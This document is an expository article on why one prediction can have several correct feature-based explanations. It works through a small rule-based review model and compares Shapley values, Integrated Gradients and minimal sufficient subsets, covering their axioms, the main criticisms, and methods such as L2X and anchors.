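# Why one prediction can have several correct feature-based explanations

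## What a feature-based explanation is, and a small model that has more than one

A feature-based explanation accounts for a particular output of a machine-learning model in terms of the parts of its input. For a model that reads film reviews, the parts are usually words. For one that classifies photographs, they are pixels or patches of pixels, and for one that assesses loan applications, they are table columns such as income, age and existing debt. The explanation either names the parts that mattered or scores every part by how much it mattered. Camburu (2020), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, calls this the most widespread form of explanation for neural networks, which chain together so many functions that nobody can simply read off the reason for an output.

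A *model* is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The output is called a *prediction* even when it doesn't concern the future, as with a sentiment score for a review. A *feature* is a part of the input to which an explanation assigns importance. An *explainer* is a method that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation of the model's prediction for that input. Such explanations are *local* because they concern one prediction, whereas a *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can differ, since a word that changes thousands of scores may have no effect in a particular review.

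### Removing features

Many explainers run the model again with some features missing and record how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods work this way and that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it analyses (such as the prediction itself or the size of the error), and how it summarises the results as an influence for each feature.

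Most models cannot run on an incomplete input. A model that takes age as an input, for example, needs some number for it. Removing a feature therefore requires a *removal rule*, a convention for what the model receives in its place. One rule inserts a neutral value, such as a black patch in a photograph. Another averages the model's output over many values drawn from a dataset. If the model accepts texts of any length, one can also delete the word. The *baseline* is the reference input with which the explained input is compared, and ideally it carries no information. Camburu gives the all-black image as a common choice in computer vision.

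A fixed removal rule gives the model an output for every selection of features as well as for the full input. The *value function*, v(S), is the output when only the features in the set S are present. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as the answer to what a feature's absence means, and the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?"

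### Weights and sets

Explainers return their results in two forms. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number, or weight. The sign of the weight shows whether the feature pushed towards the prediction or against it. Many attribution methods also require the weights to account for the whole prediction. If m is the model, x the input, b the baseline and wᵢ the weight of feature i, then

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = m(x) − m(b).

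The other form is a set of features without weights. Camburu illustrates both forms with a model that gives the sentence "The movie was very good" four stars out of five. An attribution could give "good" a weight of 3 and "very" a weight of 1, which add up to four stars. A set explanation could consist of "very" and "good".

Unlike a set, a list of weights ranks the features. A set can express a condition that the weights do not, such as that these features together were enough for the result, or that changing them would have changed it. Neither form by itself defines what "mattered" means. The Shapley value, a widely used weight, averages a feature's contributions, while the minimal sufficient subset, a widely used set, contains just enough features to yield the prediction.

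### Faithful to the model, or convincing to a person

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. To show the difference, they imagine an explainer that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use this explainer make better decisions because they trust the answers whose highlights look sensible, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a model that predicts reoffending.

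An explanation can also be faithful and implausible. Camburu describes a well-known dataset of pneumonia patients in which those with a history of asthma died less often, because hospitals had treated them sooner and more attentively. A faithful explanation of a model that had learned this pattern would list asthma as a reason for predicting low risk. A doctor would find that absurd, which is useful because it reveals a fault in the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so their approval can only measure plausibility.

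According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026), "ground truth" can refer either to the features that produce the true label in the world or to the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Most tests of explainers use the second meaning. In this sense, a *ground-truth explanation* is a correct description of how a known model reached its prediction. For the pneumonia model, that explanation includes asthma.

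Nobody can look up the true reasoning of a large neural network and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem because researchers have to rely on proxies instead, and the results can vary across tasks and models. But even when someone knows exactly how a model works, a single prediction can have more than one faithful explanation, as the following four-line model shows.

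### The review model

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, describe a hypothetical model m that scores the sentiment of a film review. The scale runs from −1, the most negative, to 1, the most positive, with 0 as neutral. The model applies the following rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. If the review contains "very good", return 0.9.
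2. Otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6.
4. Otherwise, return 0.

They apply it to two reviews:

- x1: "The movie was good, it was actually nice."
- x2: "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good."

The first review scores 0.7 because it contains "nice" and does not contain "very good". The second scores 0.9. Camburu and colleagues count any two scores at least 0.1 apart as significantly different, so 0.6 and 0.7 are different predictions, and "good" alone is not enough for the first review's score. It would be enough on a coarser scale that treated 0.6 and 0.7 as the same result.

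To remove a word, one can delete it or cover it with a blank. For these two reviews the choice makes no difference, because a blank triggers no rule and no deletion creates a "very good" that was not there before. Only "nice", "good" and "very" can affect the score of x2, so its value function has eight entries, one for each combination of the three words:

| Words of x2 present | Output |
|---|---|
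| none | 0 |
| "nice" | 0.7 |
| "good" | 0.6 |
| "very" | 0 |
| "nice", "good" | 0.7 |
| "nice", "very" | 0.7 |
| "good", "very" | 0.9 |
| all three | 0.9 |

For x1 the list is shorter: 0 with neither word, 0.6 with "good" alone, 0.7 with "nice" alone and 0.7 with both.

There is a good case that "nice" did not matter for the 0.9. The model found "very good" and returned 0.9 before reaching the rule that mentions "nice", so the score would have been the same without that word. On this view, "very" and "good" fully explain the score, and adding "nice" would wrongly suggest that the model had used it.

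The argument that "nice" did matter is based on how the score changes when other words are removed from the review. Without "good", the score falls from 0.9 to only 0.7, because "nice" is still there. If "nice" is removed as well, the score drops to 0, even though "very" remains. "Nice" by itself still scores 0.7. An explanation that lists "very" and leaves out "nice" would therefore omit the word that has the stronger effect on how the model generally scores variations of this review.

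Both sides can cite the table as support. Adding "nice" raises the output by 0.7 when no other word is present, by 0.7 when "very" is present, by 0.1 when "good" is present, and by 0 when "good" and "very" are both present. So "nice" makes a difference in three of the four situations, but not in the one that matches the review. We can't determine from the table whether only that situation should count or the other three should too. Both sides know the model completely and agree on all eight outputs, but they disagree about what it means for a word to have mattered.

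The same question arises for "good" in x1. On one reading, "nice" alone produced the 0.7, and "good" belongs to the explanation of a different prediction, 0.6. On the other, "good" also matters, because without "nice" it would have kept the score at 0.6 instead of 0. Camburu and colleagues accept both readings as ground truth. The readings do not always differ. For "The movie was good." they pick out the same word, and Camburu and colleagues suspect that such cases have kept people from noticing the difference.

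A hand-written model with four rules is enough to refute the claim that a fully known model always has exactly one correct feature-based explanation, because that takes only one counterexample. Camburu and colleagues argue that a test needs a model whose workings are known, which excludes neural networks, and that a difficulty found in a simple model will probably persist in a complicated one. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop paper that already contained the example, cites evidence that real networks learn similar rules. For example, networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another came to rely heavily on single words, treating "outdoors" as a sign that it follows and "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. A toy example cannot show how often the problem arises in large models, which has to be measured.

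### Three reasons why explanations differ

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of conflict between explanations of the same decision: different methods, different runs of the same method, and different models. Someone who receives two conflicting explanations cannot identify the source from the conflict alone, and each source calls for a different response.

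Differences between runs come from noisy estimates. An exact Shapley value requires the model's output with and without the feature for every combination of the other features. With 20 features, that is 2¹⁹, or more than half a million, combinations per feature, so software such as SHAP, a popular family of Shapley estimators, usually works from samples. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant, Alice, whom a model turns down. One run of the explainer ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan highest. A second run, with the same model and application, ranks her savings, checking account status and credit history highest. For a fixed value function, exact computation would end this disagreement. However, some apparent noise is a difference in the quantity being estimated, which depends partly on the data that stand in for absent features. A program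 that fills the gaps from the training data computes a different quantity from one that uses a compressed summary of those data.

Explanations can also differ because they describe different models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives the case of a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk, where the main driver is prior convictions in one model's explanation and age in the other's. Both explanations may be correct. Suppose a second review model returned 0.9 for any review containing "very", otherwise 0.7 for any containing "nice", and otherwise 0. It would give x1 and x2 the same scores as m, but it would ignore "good", so the review "The movie was good." would score 0 instead of the 0.6 that m returns. An explanation of the 0.9 that cites "good" is accurate for m and false for the second model, so an explanation needs to say which model it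 is about. Thackshanaramana counts models as equivalent when they assign the same labels throughout a dataset, so equivalent models can still differ in these ways.

Finally, explainers can answer different questions about the same model and input. Neither more computation nor more knowledge of the model resolves the resulting disagreement. Explainers of the review model still disagree over "nice", even though anyone can work out all eight outputs by hand, which rules out sampling error, and the four rules are given in full, which rules out confusion with a rival model. The dispute over which explanation is correct is therefore about this difference between questions, the only one of the three sources of disagreement that remains when the model is fixed and fully known.

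## The view that credit is a feature's average contribution

One way to decide how much "nice" mattered is to average its effects over every situation in which the word could have changed the score. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule of this kind in 1953 for dividing a gain among the people who produced it together. Covert and Lee (2022), in the university lecture *Shapley values*, use the example of a company. Suppose we know what profit every possible group of employees would make, and we want to decide how much of the whole company's profit to credit to each employee. There is no obvious answer, because what an employee adds depends on who else is already there.

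In a model's prediction, the features take the place of the employees and the value function v(S) takes the place of the profit. Simple ways of dividing the credit fail even on x1, "The movie was good, it was actually nice." One rule credits each word with the drop in score when it is removed. Removing "nice" lowers the score by 0.1 and removing "good" does not lower it, so the credits add up to 0.1, but the review scores 0.7. A second rule credits each word with what it scores alone. The credits are then 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.3. Both totals are wrong because either word can produce a score of 0.6 without the other, and the first rule credits that 0.6 to neither word while the second credits it to both.

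Shapley's solution adds the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. Since that change depends on the order, the credits are averaged over all orders. There are two orders for x1. If "nice" comes first, it adds 0.7 and "good" adds nothing. If "good" comes first, it adds 0.6 and "nice" adds 0.1. The averages are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", which sum to 0.7.

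The second review, x2, has three words that can affect the score, and so six orders:

| Order of arrival | "nice" adds | "good" adds | "very" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| good, nice, very | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.417 | 0.117 |

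The averages add up to 0.9, the score of the review. Words such as "movie" never change the output, so their averages are zero and including them doesn't change the other averages.

In general, let N be the set of all n features. The Shapley value of feature i is

wᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For "nice" in x2, the shares are one third for the empty set, one sixth each for "good" and "very", and one third for the two together. They are unequal for a reason. The Banzhaf value, a related measure, counts all four situations equally, and its credits for x2 add up to 0.925 instead of 0.9.

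Camburu and colleagues describe the Shapley value as a feature's average importance in a neighbourhood of the input. Here the neighbourhood is x2 and the shorter reviews made by removing some of its words. On this account, "nice" gets about three times as much credit as "very", although the model returned 0.9 without reaching the rule for "nice".

### Four axioms and why they leave one answer

Averaging over orders is one of several possible rules. The main argument for it is a theorem showing that it is the only rule that satisfies four requirements, or axioms.

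| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The credits add up to the whole gain. | w₁ + … + wₙ = v(N) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | Two features that always add the same amount get the same credit. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then wᵢ = wⱼ |
| Null player | A feature that never adds anything gets zero. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then wᵢ = 0 |
| Additivity | If two value functions are added together, so are the credits. | wᵢ(u + v) = wᵢ(u) + wᵢ(v) |

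The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Shapley value*, lists three axioms rather than four, because Shapley's own version of efficiency also covers null players. Each of the four has some appeal for explanations. Efficiency leaves no part of the score unexplained, the null player axiom gives no credit to words that never change the score, and symmetry prevents the rule from favouring a word for no reason. Additivity is useful for models that combine smaller models. If a system adds the scores of two decision trees, a word's credit in the system is the sum of its credits in the trees.

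The proof that only one rule meets all four axioms starts by splitting the value function into pieces. Each piece belongs to a group of features and adds a fixed amount when all of them are present, and nothing otherwise. For x2, the piece for "nice" is 0.7, the piece for "good" is 0.6, and the piece for "very" is zero. "Nice" and "good" together score 0.7, which is 0.6 less than the sum of their separate pieces, so the piece for that pair is −0.6. "Good" and "very" together score 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the sum of theirs, so the piece for that pair is 0.3. The piece for "nice" and "very" is zero. These pieces add up to 1.0, but the review with all three words scores 0.9, so the piece for all three is −0.1.

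Every value function with v(∅) = 0 splits into such pieces in exactly one way, as Sarpong and Commey recall in their sketch of the proof. The axioms then settle the division of each piece. Words outside the group never affect it, so they get zero. The members of the group are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total of those shares. By additivity, a word's credit is the sum of its shares:

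| Piece | Amount | "nice" | "good" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| nice + good | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| good + very | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| all three | −0.1 | −0.033 | −0.033 | −0.033 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.367 | 0.417 | 0.117 |

These are the averages from the six orders. The axioms determine every step of the derivation, but a rule that drops one of them can divide the pieces differently.

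The proof applies the axioms to value functions unrelated to the review, and one might object to this. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to apply them to the subgames of the given game and to sums and differences of those subgames. Here, the subgames are the value functions of the review with some words struck out.

### Lundberg and Lee's claim

The theorem became influential in machine learning through Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. They observed that six existing explainers all describe a prediction as a base value plus one weight per feature. They then set three conditions for the weights:

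- Local accuracy: the base value and the weights add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every situation, the feature's weight does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee claim that only the Shapley values meet all three, so any other explainer of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency. Without consistency, a developer could make a model rely more heavily on income, yet income's reported weight could fall. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) identifies this fault in the Saabas method, an earlier way of explaining decision trees that meets the other two conditions.

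However, the three conditions as printed do not quite single out the Shapley values. Another rule also meets them. It always adds "nice" before "good" and credits each word with what it adds in that order. For x1, it gives 0.7 to "nice" and 0 to "good". The credits add up to the score, absent words get nothing, and a word whose contributions all grow cannot lose credit. Lundberg and Lee build on a theorem that the economist H. Peyton Young published in 1985, which also requires symmetry. They call this requirement redundant in their setting, but the fixed-order rule is a counterexample. Only the Shapley values meet the three conditions and symmetry together.

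### A rival with similar axioms

In the same year, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a similar list of axioms to defend a different method, Integrated Gradients. It applies to models such as neural networks, whose inputs are numbers that can change gradually. The method moves from the baseline b to the input x in a straight line, so that all features change together and in proportion. At each point it measures the slope, which is how fast the output m changes with feature i, and then accumulates the slopes:

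wᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The credits add up to m(x) − m(b), a feature the model ignores gets zero, and a feature's credit in a sum of two models is the sum of its credits in each. These properties correspond to efficiency, the null player axiom and additivity. The method also has its own symmetry property.

Even so, the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number, so the output equals x₁ and x₂ never affects it. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (1, 0). For the Shapley values, we switch the features from 0 to their input values one at a time. The first switch has no effect, because the other number is still 0,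 and the second raises the output to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets an average of 0.5.

The two symmetry requirements differ on this example. Shapley's compares only what the features add to each set. Neither feature adds anything alone and each adds 1 to the other, so they must get equal credit. The requirement of Sundararajan and colleagues applies only when the two features also have the same value. Their values here, 1 and 3, are different, so it does not rule out the credits (1, 0).

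A model that returns the largest of three numbers gives a similar result. With the input (5, 4, 0) and a baseline of zeros, the first number is the largest along the entire line, so Integrated Gradients gives (5, 0, 0). For the Shapley values, the first number adds 5 if it arrives before the second and 1 if it arrives after, an average of 3. The second adds 4 if it arrives before the first and 0 if it arrives after, an average of 2. The third never adds anything, so the result is (3, 2, 0). As with "good" in x1, the question is whether the second number deserves credit because it would have determined the output if the first were absent.

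Sundararajan and colleagues claim uniqueness only among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves a related theorem. Among methods that use a single path along which no feature reverses direction, only Integrated Gradients satisfies symmetry and gives the same credits after a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The Shapley value is not a single-path method, because it averages over n! paths, each of which changes one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it meets their axioms once averaging is allowed, and call a preference between the two answers for min(1, 3) "somewhat subjective".

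Their other reasons are practical. Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network, while the number of orders soon becomes unmanageable, and mixtures of the input and the baseline may be unlike anything the network was trained on. Neither point makes (1, 0) the better account of what mattered. The methods also agree in some cases. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019) states that they give identical weights for linear models with a zero baseline, and Sarpong and Commey show that both give (0.5, 0.5) for the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients cannot run on the review model as it stands, because the model's rules test only whether a word occurs and have no values between present and absent.

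### What people answered

Lundberg and Lee collected some evidence on how people credit a runner-up. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to assign credit in two simple cases. In one, three men scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned 5 dollars, because the payment depended only on the highest score. The most common answer among 52 participants was the Shapley division, which gives the men 3, 2 and 0 dollars respectively.

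In the other case, 30 participants divided a patient's sickness score of 2 between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score would have been 5 with only one of the symptoms. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers in the two cases agreed much better with SHAP than with the explainers LIME and DeepLIFT. The comparison did not include Integrated Gradients. The sickness case is also a weak test, because any rule that divides the whole score and treats the symptoms alike gives each symptom 1, which is also its Shapley value.

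The case of the three men is more informative because (5, 0, 0) was a real alternative. But the paper does not report how many of the 52 participants gave the most common answer, which could have been nearly all of them or a small minority. Camburu and colleagues describe the result as unanimous, but the caption of the published figure does not support that. The paper also does not print the full instructions. Because the story was about money, some participants may have been thinking about fair payment. Someone can think it fair to give the second man 2 dollars and still say that the group earned 5 because the first man scored 5.

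### Whether rules for fair division suit explanations

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a good way to divide a gain need not be a good way to explain a prediction. They mainly criticize the additivity axiom, which a game theory textbook they cite describes as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Someone who asks why one model gave one score has no obvious reason to care about sums of games. But the proof fails without additivity. One could then give zero to the null players and divide the gain equally among everyone else, so that "nice", "good" and "very" would each get 0.3 for x2.

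For a linear model, the Shapley value does what people expect. If the features are independent, it equals a feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. Kumar and colleagues accept that an equal split among the features would be useless for such a model, but they argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for other models. Their example multiplies d independent features that each average zero. The expected output is zero unless all the actual values are present, so every feature gets 1/d of the output, however large or small its own value is. With the values 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to the second value doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by only 1 per cent.

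A defender can answer that the equal shares are correct because replacing either value with its average takes the output to zero, so the result depends on both in the same way. The figures of 1 per cent and 100 per cent measure something else, the relative effects of small changes. This defence is sound only for readers who want to know about credit, and Kumar and colleagues argue that many want something else, such as advice. In one of their examples, a person has x = 1 in a model that returns 2 − (x − 1)². Compared with an average output of 0, the Shapley value is +2, which could suggest that a higher x would help. But 2 is the highest possible output, so any change to x lowers it.

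They also draw on social science research, which finds that people explain an event by contrasting it with selected alternatives rather than averaging over all of them. They give the example of a beetle whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that temperature is the better explanation, since neither mutation was necessary. If the beetle has both mutations, the Shapley values are two thirds for temperature and one sixth for each mutation. That ranking agrees with Lipton's, but the mutations, which he would leave out, still receive a third of the credit.

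The Shapley value's original purpose adds some weight to the objection. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. Averaging over possible partners makes sense for a player who does not yet know which ones will turn up, but with x2 we already know that all the words are there. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes the stronger claim that the values can mislead people about which features matter.

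The best reply to the complaint about additivity is that the theorem doesn't need it. Young's version replaces both additivity and the null player axiom with consistency, which requires a feature to get the same credit in two models if it adds the same amount in every situation in both. This makes sense as a standard for explanations. Suppose one model gives 0.7 for "nice" and ignores "good", while a second gives 0.7 for "nice" and a further 0.1 for "good". In both models, "nice" always adds exactly 0.7. But under the equal split, its credit for a review with both words would fall from 0.7 in the first model to 0.4 in the second. The credit changes even though the effect of "nice" on the output does not, which is a fault in an explanation regardless of any idea of fairness.

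The reply does not settle whether absent situations should count at all. The leave-one-out score, which compares the full review with the review minus one word, gives "nice" 0.1 and "good" 0 in x1. It satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom, additivity and consistency, and fails only efficiency. So someone who thinks only the actual review matters can accept nearly all of the argument for Shapley values but deny that there is a total to divide. Efficiency is natural for a company's profit, which somebody has to receive, but it needs a separate justification for a sentiment score. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest one for scores that people use as quantities, such as insurance premiums, where the explanation should account for the full amount. Sarpong and Commey defend axioms more generally as explicit modelling choices that help people see what they disagree about, even though they do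 not prove which explanation is correct.

### Doubts about the axioms in 2025

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that efficiency and the null player axiom, which they call completeness and sensitivity, are too restrictive. They prove that any method satisfying these two axioms and additivity gives each feature roughly the slope of the model multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline. The error is zero for linear models. For other models, it depends on how strongly the model curves, provided that the method does not react too sharply to small changes in the model. All such methods therefore give nearly the same answer for nearly linear models, and they may share the product's known weaknesses, such as sometimes behaving like an edge detector on images. The result does little to constrain attributions for models with sharp bends,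 such as min(x₁, x₂), where both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) remain possible.

Of the axioms they examine, Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. It is a slightly stronger form of additivity, the axiom that Kumar and colleagues trust least. Taimeskhanov and Garreau first choose the credits for very simple models, which return 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it, and then build up the credits for other models by addition. One choice gives each feature the model's average output over all values of the other features. For the product x₁x₂ at (0.5, 0.5), with inputs between 0 and 1, each feature then gets 0.25, and the two credits add up to twice the output. Other choices lead to several existing methods, so researchers must still decide what counts as credit, but they do so when they choose credits for the simple models instead of when they choose axioms.

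### What exactly is unique

Shapley's theorem takes a value function v as given and does not determine which one to use. For any given v, exactly one division satisfies the four axioms, so anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept 0.417, 0.367 and 0.117 for x2. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that different ways of setting up the game for the same model lead to very different Shapley values, and they conclude that this makes the usual appeal to uniqueness meaningless. That conclusion is too strong if it refers to the theorem, which holds for each value function separately, but it is a fair criticism of the claim that a model's prediction has only one set of Shapley values.

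Someone also has to decide what counts as a feature. If we treat "very good" in x2 as a single feature, only two orders are possible. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its credit is 0.35 instead of 0.367, and "very good" gets 0.55. Kumar and colleagues describe the same effect in a table where one column duplicates another. Under a common choice of v, counting the duplicate as a feature can change the credits of all the columns, even though the model's predictions on real data stay the same. If the original column is a protected characteristic and the duplicate is a harmless-looking stand-in for it, two auditors could use the Shapley formula correctly and report different amounts of influence for that characteristic.

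## The view that an explanation is a smallest set of features that suffices

The Shapley value gives "nice" about two fifths of the credit for the 0.9 that the review model assigns to x2. Yet the model still returns 0.9 if we cover every word except "very good". On the sufficiency view, those two words are the explanation because together they are enough to produce the prediction, and neither is enough alone.

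One advantage of this view is that its explanations leave out redundant features. The Shapley values for x1 are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". Camburu and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from these values whether the model needs both words or only one. Another model might return 0.7 for the two words together, 0.1 for "nice" alone and 0 for "good" alone. "Nice" then adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, an average of 0.4, and "good" averages 0.3. The Shapley values are the same, but the smallest sufficient set for this model contains both words, while the one for m contains only "nice".

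People can also apply a sufficient set as a rule to new inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a sentiment model that classifies the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. A list of weights may show "not" as a positive word, and readers may wrongly expect it to be positive in other sentences. The rule "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive" applies only when both words appear.

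In the notation of the value function, a set S is a *minimal sufficient subset* for the prediction m(x) if

v(S) = m(x), and v(T) ≠ m(x) for every smaller set T contained in S.

For x1, "nice" alone gives 0.7 and the empty set gives 0, so {nice} qualifies. The pair {nice, good} also gives 0.7, but it fails the second condition because it contains {nice}. For x2, only {good, very} and the set of all three words give 0.9. "Good" alone gives 0.6 and "very" alone gives 0, so neither word can be removed from the pair. The set of all three is not minimal because it contains {good, very}, so {good, very} is the only answer.

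A sufficient set is minimal if removing any word from it would make it insufficient, even if another sufficient set has fewer words. An input could have one minimal set of two words and another of five.

### Finding a set by masking words

A review of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so explainers can't usually try them all. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use a shortcut that they call sufficient input subsets. They first choose a threshold τ and treat any output of at least τ as the same decision. They also choose a mask for absent features, usually the feature's average value in the data. The search then has three steps:

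1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the output least, and repeat until every feature is masked. Record the order.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore features in the reverse order until the output reaches τ. The restored features form a sufficient set.
3. Mask that whole set in the original input. If the output is still at least τ, look for another set among the remaining features. Otherwise stop.

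We can run this procedure on x2 with τ = 0.9 and a blank as the mask. We first mask "nice" and the words that never affect the score, because the output stays at 0.9 without them. Of the two words left, masking "very" gives 0.6 and masking "good" gives 0, so we mask "very" next and "good" last. We then restore the words in reverse order. Restoring "good" gives 0.6, and adding "very" brings the output to τ, so the subset is {good, very}. When we mask only these two words in the original review, "nice" remains but the output is 0.7, which is below τ, so the search ends.

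For a review of 100 words, the first step takes about 5,000 runs of the model, which is feasible, but the method guarantees only a weaker form of minimality. Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from the set makes the output fall below τ. The definition also requires this for removing any group of features at once. A set can meet the first condition but not the second when the effect of one word depends on another. For example, removing only "not" from "not bad" may lower the score, while removing both words may not.

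Carter and colleagues tried the method on neural networks that rate beers from written reviews. For comparison, they took the highest-ranked words from other explainers, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, using the same number of words as in their own sets. Those words alone often fell far short of the threshold. This shows that the words with the largest weights need not be enough for the decision, though it is not necessarily a fault in the other explainers, which do not aim for sufficiency. The sentences that human annotators had marked as describing the aroma also often failed to preserve the network's decision.

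The sets also showed a difference between two networks. One predicted a good aroma from "delicious" or "very nice" alone, although neither phrase is about smell. The other more often relied on combinations such as "complex aroma". Sets from one network were typically not enough for the other to make the same prediction.

### Training a network to choose the features

Repeating a search for every prediction is slow, so Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, train a network, the selector, to pick the features. Their method, L2X, looks for the k features that have the most *mutual information* with the model's output, which means that knowing them removes as much uncertainty about the output as possible. The user chooses k. Mutual information cannot be computed directly for most models, so they train a second network alongside the selector to reproduce the original model's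 output from the selected features alone, with the others set to zero. After training, the selector produces an explanation in a single pass, whereas LIME and SHAP's sampling method need thousands of runs of the model.

However, L2X does not test whether the selected features are enough for the original model. Covert and colleagues observe that the second network acts as a surrogate for the model, and that sufficiency depends on what the surrogate can recover. A selector could therefore keep "movie" in every review that scores 0.9 and "was" in every review that scores 0. The surrogate could learn this code and reproduce the scores, although m returns 0 for either word alone. The training objective does not exclude this solution, though training may not find it. Camburu's thesis also includes a model, made of a selector and a predictor, that does not always select sufficient subsets.

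A fixed k also conflicts with minimality. With k = 2, L2X has to select a redundant word along with "nice" for x1, and with k = 1 it cannot return a sufficient set for x2. Yoon, Jordon and Schaar remove this restriction in *INVASE*. They train a selector with the help of a predictor and a baseline network, and the number of selected features can vary between inputs.

### Rules that almost always hold

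Reading a sufficient set as a rule can produce a false rule. For x1, the set {nice} would become "if a review contains 'nice', the score is 0.7", but x2 contains "nice" and scores 0.9. The set passed a test in which the other words were blank, which doesn't cover reviews with different words in their place.

Ribeiro and colleagues address this by varying the rest of the input. Their explainer keeps the words in a candidate rule A and replaces others at random with words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. A is an *anchor* if

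P(m(z) = m(x)) ≥ 0.95,

where z is a random text produced in this way. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that seems to make the prediction most stable. It estimates that stability from samples, so even the 95 per cent holds only with high probability. When several rules pass, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one that applies to the most inputs.

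In one example, a system that answers questions about a photograph is asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" and replies "dog". The anchor is the single word "What". The system also answers "dog" when asked what floor the picture features. In a user study, people with anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people with linear weights or no explanation.

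For x1, {nice} is a perfect anchor. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, so "very" can replace only "actually", the review's one adverb. The rule keeps the next word, "nice", so "very good" never appears in the random texts and the score is always 0.7.

### Guarantees for every possible replacement

A stricter standard allows no exceptions. A set S guarantees the prediction if

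m(z) = m(x) for every possible input z that agrees with x on S.

An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set of features that would no longer suffice if any feature were removed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, write such explanations as rules of the form "if these features have these values, then the model returns this class". Unlike the rule we read from {nice}, these rules have no counterexamples among the permitted inputs.

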